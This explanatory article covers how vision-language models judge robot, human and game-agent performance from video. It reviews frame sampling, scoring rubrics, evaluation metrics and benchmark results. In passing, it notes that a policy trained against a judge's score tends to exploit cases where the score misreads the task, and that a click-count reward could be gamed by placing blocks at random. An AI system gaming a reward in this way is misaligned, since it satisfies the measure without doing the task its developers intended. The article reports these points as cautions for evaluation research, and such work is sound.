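# Why vision models judge behaviour from video less well than humans, and what this means for visual rewards

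## What is a video judge, and what is it used for?

A video judge is a model that takes a recording of an agent and a description of its task, and returns a verdict on how the agent did. The agent is a system that acts in an environment, such as a robot or a program that plays a game. Most video judges today are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video along with text and answer in text. Video judges are in demand because paying people to watch every recording is expensive. A single robot-learning experiment can yield thousands of rollouts (recorded attempts at a task), as Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out in *FailBench*.

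The verdicts can be badly wrong. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) describes a robot arm told to pull out a drawer. The gripper failed to grasp the handle and fell away to the right, and the drawer stayed shut. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google VLM trained on robot data, gave the video 5 out of 5.

Lee and colleagues then asked the same model to describe the video in detail. The model got the scene right, including a can labelled "Green Beans" in the background. But it also described the gripper's fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box along, which the recording does not show. They suspect that the model sees partial evidence and fills in what usually happens in such a scene. That seems plausible, but the description came from a separate prompt, so it is only indirect evidence of how the model arrived at its score. In another rollout the arm did open the drawer,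 and the model gave it 2 out of 5. The 5 for the shut drawer is a false positive, a failure that the judge counts as a success, and the 2 for the open drawer is a false negative, a success that it counts as a failure.

### From video to verdict

Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, is a good example to work through because its design is public and Lee and colleagues built their judge on it.

A VLM receives only a small number of still images from a video, and choosing them is called frame sampling. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) cut their recordings into clips of about seven seconds and kept one frame per second, which reduced 211 frames to eight. Navasardyan and colleagues gave the whole clip to models that accept video and 32 evenly spaced stills to the others. In a one-minute rollout, those stills are about two seconds apart. A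 gripper can slip off a handle in half a second, so the slip can fall between two stills. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) states that "no encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame."

The remaining frames go to an image encoder, a neural network that cuts each frame into square patches and turns the pixels in each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). *AdaCodec* (2026), a paper on more efficient video encoding, calculates that Qwen3-VL divides a frame of 512 by 512 pixels into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, each 16 pixels wide. The model then merges each block of two by two patches into one visual token, which leaves 256 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The encoder can also process frames in pairs, with 256 tokens per pair, so 32 frames of this size would produce 16 × 256 = 4,096 tokens.

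Processing those tokens takes computation, so designers reduce their number by sampling fewer frames or pooling the tokens within a frame. These reductions risk erasing small objects and short events.

According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small two-layer network connects vision to language. It does the merging and gives each visual token the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then handles images much as it handles text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, where image vectors sit in the model's context like any other token and the model attends to both image and text tokens as it writes its answer. Qwen3-VL also inserts timestamps as text, so its answers can refer to specific moments in the video.

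The remaining input is the instruction, usually with a rubric. The one that Lee and colleagues wrote concerns only the final state of the scene:

- 1: no change that bears on the goal
- 2: a small but insufficient change
- 3: good progress, with a major requirement or several requirements unmet
- 4: right in region and intent, with one minor requirement missed
- 5: every requirement met

The language model then writes its answer, and a program extracts the number. The 5 is text the model produced as a likely continuation of some visual tokens, an instruction and a rubric, and no step measures how far the drawer moved.

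Older judges work differently. They rest on models such as CLIP, a pair of encoders trained so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. The judge encodes the video (or a single frame) as a vector *v* and the task description as a vector *t*, and its output is the cosine similarity of the two:

similarity = (*v* · *t*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*t*‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and is high when the vectors point the same way. This method takes little compute and needs no training on the task, but it can't use a rubric, and a similarity of 0.27 is hard to interpret. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard such scores as a rough semantic prior, which engineers often have to normalise or cut off at a threshold before using it as a reward.

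### What a judge returns, and what people do with it

A success detector returns yes or no. Other judges return a progress score, which grades how far the rollout got, as in the five-point rubric. A third kind of output is a preference: given two rollouts of the same task, the judge picks the better one. Developers often turn preferences into scores by fitting a utility *u* to each rollout, with

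P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

Only differences in *u* matter here, so a utility of 3 has no meaning by itself. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 114 methods and warn that outputs of the same form can measure different things. A number between 0 and 1 might be a probability of success or the share of the task completed. Some methods instead estimate the time left, and some return several judgements at once.

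The choice of output affects how well robots learn. In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained VLMs to give either a yes-or-no reward or a progress score, then trained robot policies on each. (A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose its actions.) Policies learned almost as well from the progress scores as from the simulator's true reward, and clearly worse from the yes-or-no verdicts. Grading progress more finely than five levels made little difference, and people find five levels easier to apply consistently.

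Four uses account for most of the interest in video judges.

**Reward.** In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its expected reward. A video judge that supplies this reward is called a reward model. Lee and colleagues used one to train a real robot arm, with one score at the end of each attempt.

A judge can act as a **data filter**, sorting recordings so that the policy learns only from the good ones. Du and colleagues used their detector to pick out successful demonstrations of inserting and removing gears, then trained policies to imitate those. The policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of attempts, depending on the gear and the task, with 20 attempts for each.

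A video judge can rank agents by scoring the rollouts of their policies. The alternative is human evaluation, which often covers too few trials for a confident ranking. Navasardyan and colleagues cite 20 to 30 real-world trials per policy as typical.

A robot can use a video judge while it works to detect a failed step and retry it. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents this as a main use of the model's progress estimates. It reports that the model classifies progress with 57.4% accuracy, higher than the competing models in its comparison.

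These uses place different demands on a judge. If a judge gives every rollout one point too many, the ranking stays the same, but a robot that retries whenever the score falls below 4 will skip some retries it needed. In a data filter, a false positive adds a failed attempt to the examples to imitate. Liang and colleagues consider reward the most demanding use, because the policy optimises against the score and so tends to find cases where the score doesn't reflect how well the task was done.

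### How to measure a judge

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human label, is the obvious measure of a judge, but it is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. If eight out of ten rollouts are successes, a judge that always answers "success" is 80% accurate.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of successes that the judge gets right and the share of failures that it gets right.

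balanced accuracy = ½ × (successes judged correctly / all successes + failures judged correctly / all failures)

| Judge | Successes right (of 8) | Failures right (of 2) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "success" | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Always "failure" | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Misses two successes, catches both failures | 6 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Plain accuracy gives the same score to the always-"success" judge and the one that catches both failures. Balanced accuracy scores any constant answer at 0.50, the same as a coin toss. Navasardyan and colleagues chose it because their test draws on 14 sources with different shares of failures. It can be calculated only when both outcomes are present, so one of their sources, which contains only failures, has no balanced accuracy of its own.

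When successes are rare, a judge with good balanced accuracy can still be wrong in most of its "success" verdicts. For example, a judge might be right on 80% of successes and 80% of failures, while a weak policy succeeds in 10 attempts out of 100, which is about the rate at which the arm in the drawer task started. The judge will pass 8 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures, so fewer than a third of its 26 "success" verdicts will be correct. Anyone who plans to use a judge early in training should probably also check what share of its "success" verdicts are correct.

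For progress scores, Lee and colleagues use the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the true one:

MAE = (1/*N*) Σ |judge's score − true score|

On the five-point scale, the largest possible error is 4, which is the judge's error on the shut drawer if the true score was 1. Like accuracy, mean absolute error can make a judge that gives every video the same score look good. If the true scores are 5 for the eight successes above and 1 for the two failures, a judge that always gives 5 has a mean absolute error of 0.8. A judge that gives every success a 4 and every failure a 2 has a higher error, 1.0, although it separates the two groups perfectly.

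Pairwise accuracy, the share of rollout pairs that a judge puts in the same order as people do, would distinguish the two judges. The ten rollouts contain 16 pairs of one success and one failure. The judge that gives 4s and 2s orders all 16 correctly, while the judge that always gives 5 scores both rollouts in each pair the same. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the level of the scores, so a judge can order every pair correctly and still rate all the failures above the threshold for success.

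### The first VLM success detectors

Du and colleagues gave the problem much of its present form in 2023 by treating success detection as visual question answering. The model receives a clip and a question based on a fixed template, such as whether the agent successfully placed the cactus left of the sofa, and answers yes or no. They used a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a VLM from DeepMind. Human raters had marked whether each attempt succeeded and at which frame, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

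Without further training, Flamingo was close to chance at judging task attempts in a simulated household. After training on more than half a million labelled recordings, its balanced accuracy was 83.4% on new attempts at familiar tasks and 85.0% on attempts by new agents. A detector built specifically for the household did about as well, at 80.6% and 85.4%. People score around 88% rather than 100% on the same measure because raters disagree with each other. On tasks absent from the training data, Flamingo fell to 59.3% and the purpose-built detector to 49.9%, which is no better than guessing.

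On the gear tasks, broad pretraining helped when the camera angle changed. With the familiar camera, purpose-built detectors were more accurate than Flamingo, scoring 98.4% against 94.4% for inserting the medium gear. When Du and colleagues switched to a camera on the other side of the basket, the purpose-built detector dropped to 53.1% and Flamingo only to 89.8%. Everyday video filmed from a person's own viewpoint was much harder, and the trained model's balanced accuracy was 99% on its training clips but 62% on clips from unseen videos. The approach therefore generalised far better to a new camera angle than to a new task.

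In the household set-up, an attempt counted as a success if the model answered yes to any of its clips. This gives the judge many chances to make a false positive. If each attempt had ten clips and the judge wrongly answered yes to 5% of clips, with independent errors, about 40% of failed attempts would count as successes.

A year later, another group tried a VLM judge and decided against it. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) built a system in which language models keep inventing new tasks for a simulated robot and write the code for each environment. Nobody knows the tasks in advance, so the system needs a success detector that can handle any of them. The group gave the VLMs one snapshot per second, the task description and the environment code. In the prompt, they told the model to make an educated guess if unsure, and in the next line to answer that the robot had failed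 if unsure. In preliminary tests, they found the VLMs "not yet accurate enough", but they report no figure.

Faldor and colleagues had a language model write a success-checking function instead. For the task "run forward", the function reads the robot's position from the simulator and checks whether it has passed a certain point. In a study with 50 participants, human evaluations agreed with these functions 72.7% of the time, so the code was imperfect too. It also needs access to the simulator's internal state, which isn't available in a real kitchen or a closed-source game. Some goals are hard to express in code, such as arranging boxes to look like an elephant, an example Faldor and colleagues give. They expected VLMs to eventually become good enough to judge such tasks.

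## How far behind humans are models when they judge robots and people on video?

In tests from 2026 across many robots and tasks, the best models were right about three times in four when judging whether a robot had succeeded. On one common robot arm, they were right more than nine times in ten. They were much worse at judging how well a robot or a person carried out the task.

Few of these tests score people and models on the same clips. Most treat the human label as the truth, so a score of 100% would mean complete agreement with whoever labelled the video. People fall short of that too, and the raters in Du and colleagues' household study scored around 88%. A model that scores 77% may therefore be closer to 10 points behind people than 23, although the 77% and 88% come from different recordings.

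### Did the robot succeed?

Navasardyan and colleagues released FailBench in September 2026 to test success detectors on data their developers had not used. It contains 2,197 attempts, 1,176 of them failures, from 14 public datasets. Twelve of the datasets show real robots and two are simulated.

Three quarters of the failures in FailBench happened on their own, for example when a policy missed its target. In most of the others, someone made the mistake on purpose or researchers turned a success into a failure afterwards. Staged failures can leave traces, and a judge that recognises them can score well without following the task. The group kept each dataset's labels, inspected about a quarter of the sample by hand, and replaced attempts whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. It also left out attempts with an in-between grade, such as "suboptimal" or "partial progress", from three of the datasets.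 Judges have to deal with such attempts in practice, so FailBench is probably somewhat easier than everyday use.

Of the 13 models in the comparison, six are general-purpose VLMs. The other seven had extra training on robot work or on failure detection, and none of them scored above 0.63. These are the four leaders:

| Model | Mean balanced accuracy | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
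| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Each model's results vary much more between datasets than the average results vary between models. All four models did best on RoboFAC, a set of 60 clips in which a human operator staged the mistakes. All four did worst on a set of assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether two parts made contact (Gemini 3 Flash did equally badly on one other dataset). Gemma made one error in 20 on RoboFAC but about eight in 20 on assembly, so testing it only on RoboFAC would greatly underestimate its error rate on assembly.

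Natural failures generally seem harder to judge. On the eight datasets with natural failures, the published scores average about 0.74 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.72 for Gemma. On the four with staged or constructed failures, they average about 0.81 for both models. The size of this difference is uncertain because four datasets are few, and they also differ in robots and cameras.

The best model also depends on the dataset. On PhAIL, where a robot moves items from one bin to another, Gemini 3 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 and Gemma 0.67. But PhAIL contributes only 13 successes, so changing the verdict on one of them moves balanced accuracy by almost 0.04. On a set of 30 scripted kitchen failures, Gemma caught 73% and Gemini 40%.

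The models mostly make different mistakes. In an average pair, both models were wrong on only 28% of the attempts that at least one misjudged. Even so, a majority vote of the three strongest models scored only 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, and cost about three times as much.

#### The models of autumn 2026

Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested four newer models in October to compare them with its own open judge, RoboJev-27B. The main test set has 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. Another 459 attempts come from labs and robots that were not in RoboJev's robot training data.

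| Model | SO-101, balanced accuracy | Other labs and robots, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |

Both sets draw on collections that FailBench also sampled, which allows a rough comparison over time. On FailBench's clips from the SO-101 collection, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78, with video from three cameras. The autumn models scored above 0.9 with four still images from one camera. Some of this increase may come from the choice of clips, because FailBench used only rollouts from the collection's most successful policy, whose failures may be harder to spot than those of weaker policies.

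There is no sign of progress on the other collection. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on FailBench's selection of 120 clips, and the newer models scored between 0.74 and 0.79 on Chen's larger selection. The drop from the first column to the second is also hard to interpret. The second set is new to RoboJev, but there is no particular reason to think it is new to GPT-6 Astra, which still lost 15 points. The clips may be harder, or their labels worse. Navasardyan and colleagues note that there is no documented human check of this collection's labels, and they reviewed the clips themselves before using them.

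Chen's third set consists of 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers shared publicly. The person who labelled them could not tell the outcome in 65 of them, about a third. On the other 135, the four commercial models agreed with the labeller 93% to 94% of the time. So on clear videos of this kind, the newest models come close to a human labeller.

The four images came from the start, the end and two points in between. More images might have raised the scores, though perhaps not by much. The open model that Chen used to build RoboJev rose from 77.4% to 79.4% on the second set when it received ten images and a slightly different prompt. Chen's comparison does not include Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.

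### How far did the robot get?

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how wrong a judge is. RoboRewardBench, which Lee and colleagues published in January 2026, uses a progress score on the five-point rubric instead. It has 2,831 recordings of 14 types of robot, and the group tested 22 VLMs on it.

A thousand of the recordings come from RoboArena, a project in which several labs run policies on real robots and human evaluators score each rollout from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted those scores to the five levels. The other recordings start from demonstrations, nearly all of them successful, so the group had to create failures from them. For some examples, they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has made partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove". They made other examples by cutting the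 video short without changing the instruction. A human annotator then checked every test example, and the group discarded those whose score didn't fit the video.

| Model | Mean absolute error, all recordings | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
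| Qwen2.5-VL Instruct (3B) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

An error of 0.67 means that the score is off by two thirds of a level on average. A judge with this error might be one level off on two videos out of three, which is tolerable for most purposes, or it might be exactly right on five videos out of six and give a 5 to a complete failure, like the shut drawer, on the sixth. If all five scores were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2, and one that guessed at random would have an error of 1.6. The real mix of scores is different, but the comparison suggests that the leading models' scores carry a lot of information and the weakest model's scores carry little or none.

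Most of the models in the table did worse on RoboArena than overall. RoboArena's failures are natural, like those in FailBench, but its evaluators also scored on a 100-point scale without this rubric, so part of the extra error may come from a difference in how people grade.

Performance again varied greatly between datasets. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of household tasks and 1.37 on a set of tabletop tasks with a different robot. On one collection of picking and stacking tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all 22 models, at 0.40, while GPT-5's was 1.17. But Gemini 3 Pro's error was 1.49 on a dataset in which the robot pushes and turns objects without grasping them.

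Lee and colleagues built RoboReward 8B, the overall leader, and trained it on recordings from many of the same datasets as their benchmark, with different task descriptions. In FailBench it reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.62. That is a reason to treat its first place as evidence of how well it does on Lee and colleagues' benchmark more than of how well it judges robots in general.

### Which attempt was better?

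People often find it easier to compare two attempts than to score one. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested whether reward models ranked RoboArena rollouts in the same order as human evaluators. In RoboArena, several policies attempt the same task on the same robot from similar starting positions, and the evaluator doesn't know which policy is which. Tian and colleagues calculated pairwise accuracy over all pairs of rollouts with different human scores, where chance is 0.50.

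They chose three models that represent the main ways of building a robot reward model:

- ReWiND learns from expert demonstrations to output the share of the video that has elapsed, and to output zero for artificially disturbed versions.
- GVL is a prompting method. It asks a general VLM, here GPT-5, to analyse the frames and then give each one a value.
- Dopamine is a VLM with further training on progress labels.

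The three models had a pairwise accuracy of 0.72 to 0.77 on simple pick-and-place tasks. Their accuracy fell to the low or mid 0.60s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position. It was only 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard with an eraser.

Two recordings show models rewarding robots despite their mistakes. In one, Tian and colleagues' own robot was instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In the other, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some beside the plate, and the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising during the spill. Both robots made visible progress towards the goal, and the models appear to reward that progress and give too little weight to the mistakes.

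Two features of the experiment make the exact figures less certain. It counts every pair whose human scores differ, even slightly, and people would not agree on all of those pairs either. It also adds up rewards over all steps of a rollout, so a slow attempt could have a higher total than a quick one if the recordings differ in length. Neither feature would easily explain why accuracy falls as the tasks get more complex, unless close scores or unequal lengths are more common in the complex tasks.

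#### Why a common metric misses this

Developers of progress models often report value-order correlation instead. They take a video of an expert doing the task, have the model assign a value *v* to each of its *T* frames, and compare the order of the values with the order of the frames:

VOC = Spearman correlation of (*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₜ) with (1, 2, …, *T*), where *t* = *T* for the last frame

Spearman correlation uses only ranks. It is 1 if the values rise with every frame, −1 if they fall with every frame, and around 0 if they have no relation to time.

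In an expert video the task gets closer to completion nearly all the time, so a good judge should have a high correlation. But a judge that receives the frames in order could get a correlation of 1 while ignoring what they show, by giving the first of ten frames 0.1, the second 0.2 and so on. It would give the same values to a robot that spills the nuts or never touches the cup, so it could not rank those attempts. Expert videos contain no moment at which the right value goes down, so the metric doesn't test whether the model would lower it. Lee and colleagues make a similar complaint about OpenGVL, a public leaderboard that uses this metric on six tasks and only on successful demonstrations.

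*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how models judge errors and repairs, using 2,792 recordings of 35 tasks for two-armed robots. In some recordings, the robot makes an error and carries on regardless. In others, it tries to repair the error, successfully or not. A good judge should lower its predicted value at the error and raise it again only after a successful repair. Liu and colleagues found that some models scored well on forward progress but responded poorly when the robot lost progress. Some predicted values rose while the video played backwards. Models that followed the instruction and the progress well still had trouble recognising a successful repair.

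### How well was it done?

A success detector does not distinguish clean successes from flawed ones, and many successes are flawed. In Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues' (2026) *RoboGrade*, a collection of 2,301 real robot recordings from November 2026, 39% of the successes involved a harmful event such as a collision or spill, a repeated attempt at some step, or both.

The group's quality score runs from 0 to 5. A finished task starts at 5. An unfinished one starts at 4*p*, where *p* is the share of its milestones that the robot reached. From this the score subtracts penalties:

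score = start − harm − retries − unrecoverable

The score drops by 0.5 for minor harm and by 2 for severe harm. It also drops by 0.5 for one or two retries and by 1 for three or more. An unfinished attempt loses another point if the robot can no longer complete the task from where it stopped. A robot that drops a cylinder once, then tries again and installs it, scores 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.

The best of eleven VLMs gave exactly the right score to 58.0% of the recordings. The highest balanced accuracy was 57.1% for the severity of harm and 58.4% for the number of retries. If each has three levels, as in the penalties, guessing would give 33%, so the best models do better than chance but still misjudge many recordings.

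It is less clear how well people would do on the same questions. Two annotators who compared 200 pairs of recordings agreed on 88% of them, but choosing the better of two is easier than giving an exact score. The reference labels were also drafted by a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which could request close-ups and extra frames, and people reviewed half of them. Reviewers who audited 400 unflagged labels agreed with 90%. Some of the gap in RoboGrade is therefore between VLMs and another VLM with access to more visual information.

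A smaller experiment in the same paper compares two reward models directly with a person. A reviewer ranked 10 to 15 attempts at each of three tasks. This ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with Robometer-4B's scores and 0.41 with RoboReward 8B's. Among the successful attempts alone, the correlation was 0.22 for both models. Three tasks and one reviewer don't prove much, but the results fit the other evidence that most of what these models get right is the difference between success and failure.

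*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms. The models first judged whether the robot had succeeded and then, where it had, whether the quality was high, medium or low. Their uncertainty had little correlation with whether they were right, so sending only the uncertain verdicts to a human would have left many of the errors uncorrected.

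#### A direct comparison on generated video

*RoboGaze* (2026) has the clearest comparison between people and models, although it uses generated videos of robots rather than real recordings. Engineers use such videos as training data, but these videos contain errors that no real recording would, such as a hand passing through a cup. The benchmark has 914 clips of robot tasks from five video generators. The clips are between 5 and 149 seconds long, and human annotators marked every visible failure with its time and a description.

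The judge has to produce the same kind of list. Its score is an F1, which combines precision (how much of the judge's list is right) and recall (how much of the human list it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Descriptions rarely match word for word, so a language model rates how similar they are and gives partial credit. Its ratings correlate at 0.79 with human ratings. To measure human agreement, three senior annotators each labelled a subset of 180 clips, and their lists were compared with one another using the same metric.

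| Judge | F1, plain prompting | F1, RoboGaze method | Failure-free clips recognised, plain | Failure-free clips recognised, RoboGaze method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.2 | 66.4 | 19% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.6 | 64.1 | 16% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 18% | 88% |
| People, compared with each other | 74.6 | | 93% | |

In plain prompting, the model gets the frames and is told to reason step by step and list the failures. The best model then scores 44 points below people and reports a failure in four out of five clips that contain none. The usual complaint about VLMs is the opposite, that they report success too often. A likely reason for the difference is that the prompt asks for failures, which tends to make a model report some even when there are none.

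*RoboGaze* introduces a method of the same name that uses the same models without further training. It splits the task into steps and the video into four-second windows, then matches the windows to the steps. For each step it runs up to three separate checks, for instance on the robot's body or on physical plausibility. A final prompt, called the critic, has the model check the findings against the video and discard any that the video doesn't support. With an open model, Gemma4-31B, removing the critic cut the share of failure-free clips recognised as such from 86% to 21%. The short windows also matter, because on the long clips 16 evenly spaced frames miss 68% of the annotated events altogether.

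With this method, the best model is about eight points behind people. So most of the original gap came from how the model was used, and a low score under plain prompting is weak evidence that a model can't detect the failure. The remaining gap is concentrated in physical plausibility and image quality, where the annotators also disagree most. It is unclear how well these findings apply to recordings of real robots, whose failures tend to be less bizarre.

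#### People doing exercises and sports

Researchers have studied how to judge the quality of human movement on video for longer, under the name "action quality assessment". *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, April 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and the largest Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models on this task. The models had to judge, for example, whether someone kept their back straight during an exercise, or what score a dive received.

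| Task | Measure | Chance | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body position in still images of exercises | balanced accuracy | 0.43 | 0.60 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Following a guideline in fitness videos | balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.57 (Qwen3-VL) |
| Errors in squats and overhead presses | balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.56 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Figure-skating scores | rank correlation | 0 | 0.28 (Qwen3-VL) |
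| Diving scores | rank correlation | 0 | 0.26 (InternVL3.5) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model on still images, had a correlation of only 0.06 on diving. The skating and diving correlations compare models with expert judges, and an ordinary viewer might not match those judges well either. This is less of an excuse on squats, where the annotated errors are ones a gym instructor would point out.

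Monte e Freitas and colleagues tried to help the models by cropping the video to the athlete, drawing the skeleton on top, describing correct form in the prompt and asking for a careful description first. Each method helped in some cases and hurt in others. Showing the model examples of a good and a bad performance worked better for skating scores and still images, but not reliably for the fitness videos.

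The models also tended to call an exercise correct whatever the video showed, and their answers changed depending on whether the same guideline was worded as a description of good form or bad form. To remove both effects, the group showed two performances and asked which was better, so a general belief that people do push-ups properly would not help. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 80% of the time on still images, but no model did better than 62% on the video tasks, and the best result on squats and presses was 52%, with chance at 50%. The bias therefore accounts for only a small part of the poor results. The models did considerably better when the two dives or skating elements were far apart in score, so they can detect large differences in quality but miss smaller ones.

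## How well do models judge play in video games and simulated worlds?

How well models judge play in video games depends mostly on how fine a judgement the task requires. The best models estimate a player's rough progress from video almost as well as people do. They are much less reliable at deciding whether a particular part of a game works, such as whether spikes hurt a character who touches them. Code that inspects the game's internal state is far better at this, where such code is possible.

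### Tasks without a score

If a game keeps score, a program can usually read the score, so nobody needs a model to judge the video. But Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and build with them, has no score for building a good house. To write one, a programmer would have to decide in advance what counts as a house, where it may stand and which styles are acceptable, and would probably forget something.

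In 2023, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, in *BEDD*, turned four such tasks from the MineRL BASALT competitions into a standard benchmark:

- find a cave
- make a waterfall and photograph it (the agent takes the "photograph" by ending the attempt with the waterfall in view)
- build an animal pen next to a village house and get two matching farm animals into it
- build a new house in a village, in the style of its neighbours and without damaging the village

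The agent gets only the screen image and acts through keyboard and mouse commands. Human players took about a minute on average to find a cave and six and a half minutes to build a house.

Milani and colleagues looked at simple substitutes for a score, such as the number of right clicks, which roughly tracks how many blocks a player places. People building houses clicked around 180 times per attempt. An agent that never places a block has not built a house, so the count can reveal some failures. But an agent rewarded for each click could scatter blocks at random, and the group warns against training on such numbers.

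The benchmark therefore relies on human judges. Each judge watches videos of two agents doing the same task, says which did better (or calls a draw), explains the choice and answers some narrower questions, such as which player seemed more human. 65 paid workers made 3,049 of these comparisons between 17 agents. TrueSkill, a rating system, then converted the results into a skill estimate for each agent. These ratings are much like the utilities that developers fit to preferences, but TrueSkill also estimates how uncertain each rating is. Two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best program scored 0.73, and an agent that acted at random scored −1.35.

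The comparisons took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each, which is too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to an agent. Milani and colleagues proposed automatic judges for quick feedback during development but still require human judges for the final evaluation.

### Early automatic judges

In an early attempt, *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained six neural networks to tell whether a person or a program was steering a character across a large 3D game map. They focused on how human the player looked because agents could already complete the task. Some networks received the character's coordinates and others received the video frames. Two received a single picture of a whole run, such as the character's path seen from above.

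Human opinions were too expensive to use for training, so the group trained the networks to tell whether a person or a program was playing. It then compared the networks with human raters. The easier test was whether a network agreed with most raters about which of two runs looked more human. The harder test was whether its ranking of the programs' runs matched a ranking by the share of raters who found each one human-like. The best networks did well at separating people from programs, but the group writes that predicting the finer judgements "remains unsolved". One likely reason is that a network can learn to recognise a program from details that people don't notice or don't care about.

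A year later, a collection of Minecraft tasks called MineDojo included its own judge, MineCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on Minecraft videos. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested MineCLIP on pairs of recordings of the same task in which expert players had picked a winner. Its average F1 was 34.6 out of 100, while a coin toss would score about 50 if each side won equally often. MineCLIP did reasonably well on mining, at 73, but scored 11 on survival tasks and 0 on exploration. Zheng and colleagues think it fails to capture complex events, which seems plausible because exploring is hard to recognise without following a longer stretch of play.

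*ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether general VLMs could follow a task with several steps. The dataset has more than 4,000 videos: over 3,000 from a simulated home, more than 900 of real scenes and 53 from Minecraft. Each video shows one to eight actions, such as opening a drawer and taking out a banana. The model has to pick the matching description from a set. CLIP received 32 frames per video, ViCLIP (a smaller model built for video) received 8, and GPT-4o received 16. GPT-4o had to describe and summarise the frames before scoring the candidate descriptions.

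All three models recognised objects well. CLIP and ViCLIP had trouble with actions and with properties such as whether a light was on, and GPT-4o had trouble with more complex actions such as heating food. The hardest sets contained videos of the same actions in different orders. In one video, someone puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks up the fork, and in another the person picks up the fork first. On these sets, CLIP and ViCLIP barely beat a judge that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4o's score fell by about half once the videos had eight actions.

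Even CLIP did fairly well on long sequences where the order didn't matter for the choice. The group had averaged CLIP's vectors over all frames, which removed any information about order. A judge can therefore do well on some long tasks just by recognising the objects in them.

Wybitul and colleagues also found that the models did worse in the simulated home than on real videos of similar tasks, and they suspect this is because simulated scenes are less like the training data. Models could have the same problem with games. But 53 Minecraft clips with at most three actions each are too few to show whether they do, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

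### Where models come close to human judges

#### Minecraft

Zheng and colleagues' own judge, AutoEval, did much better than MineCLIP. It uses GPT-4o, which writes criteria for the task, such as what counts as progress in hunting a sheep. GPT-4o then receives one frame in 30 from the recording, looks for evidence on six aspects of the performance and scores each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The group compares two recordings by their scores.

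The group reports 91.5% agreement with expert players. This figure is the average of six F1 scores, one for each aspect. Task progress, the aspect closest to success, has the lowest of the six, at 84.0. Creativity has the highest, at 100. The score for progress also varies with the type of task:

| Task type | MineCLIP, F1 | AutoEval with GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 11 | 100 |
| Exploration | 0 | 100 |
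| Building | 45 | 85 |
| Mining | 73 | 73 |
| Crafting | 44 | 62 |
| Average | 34.6 | 84.0 |

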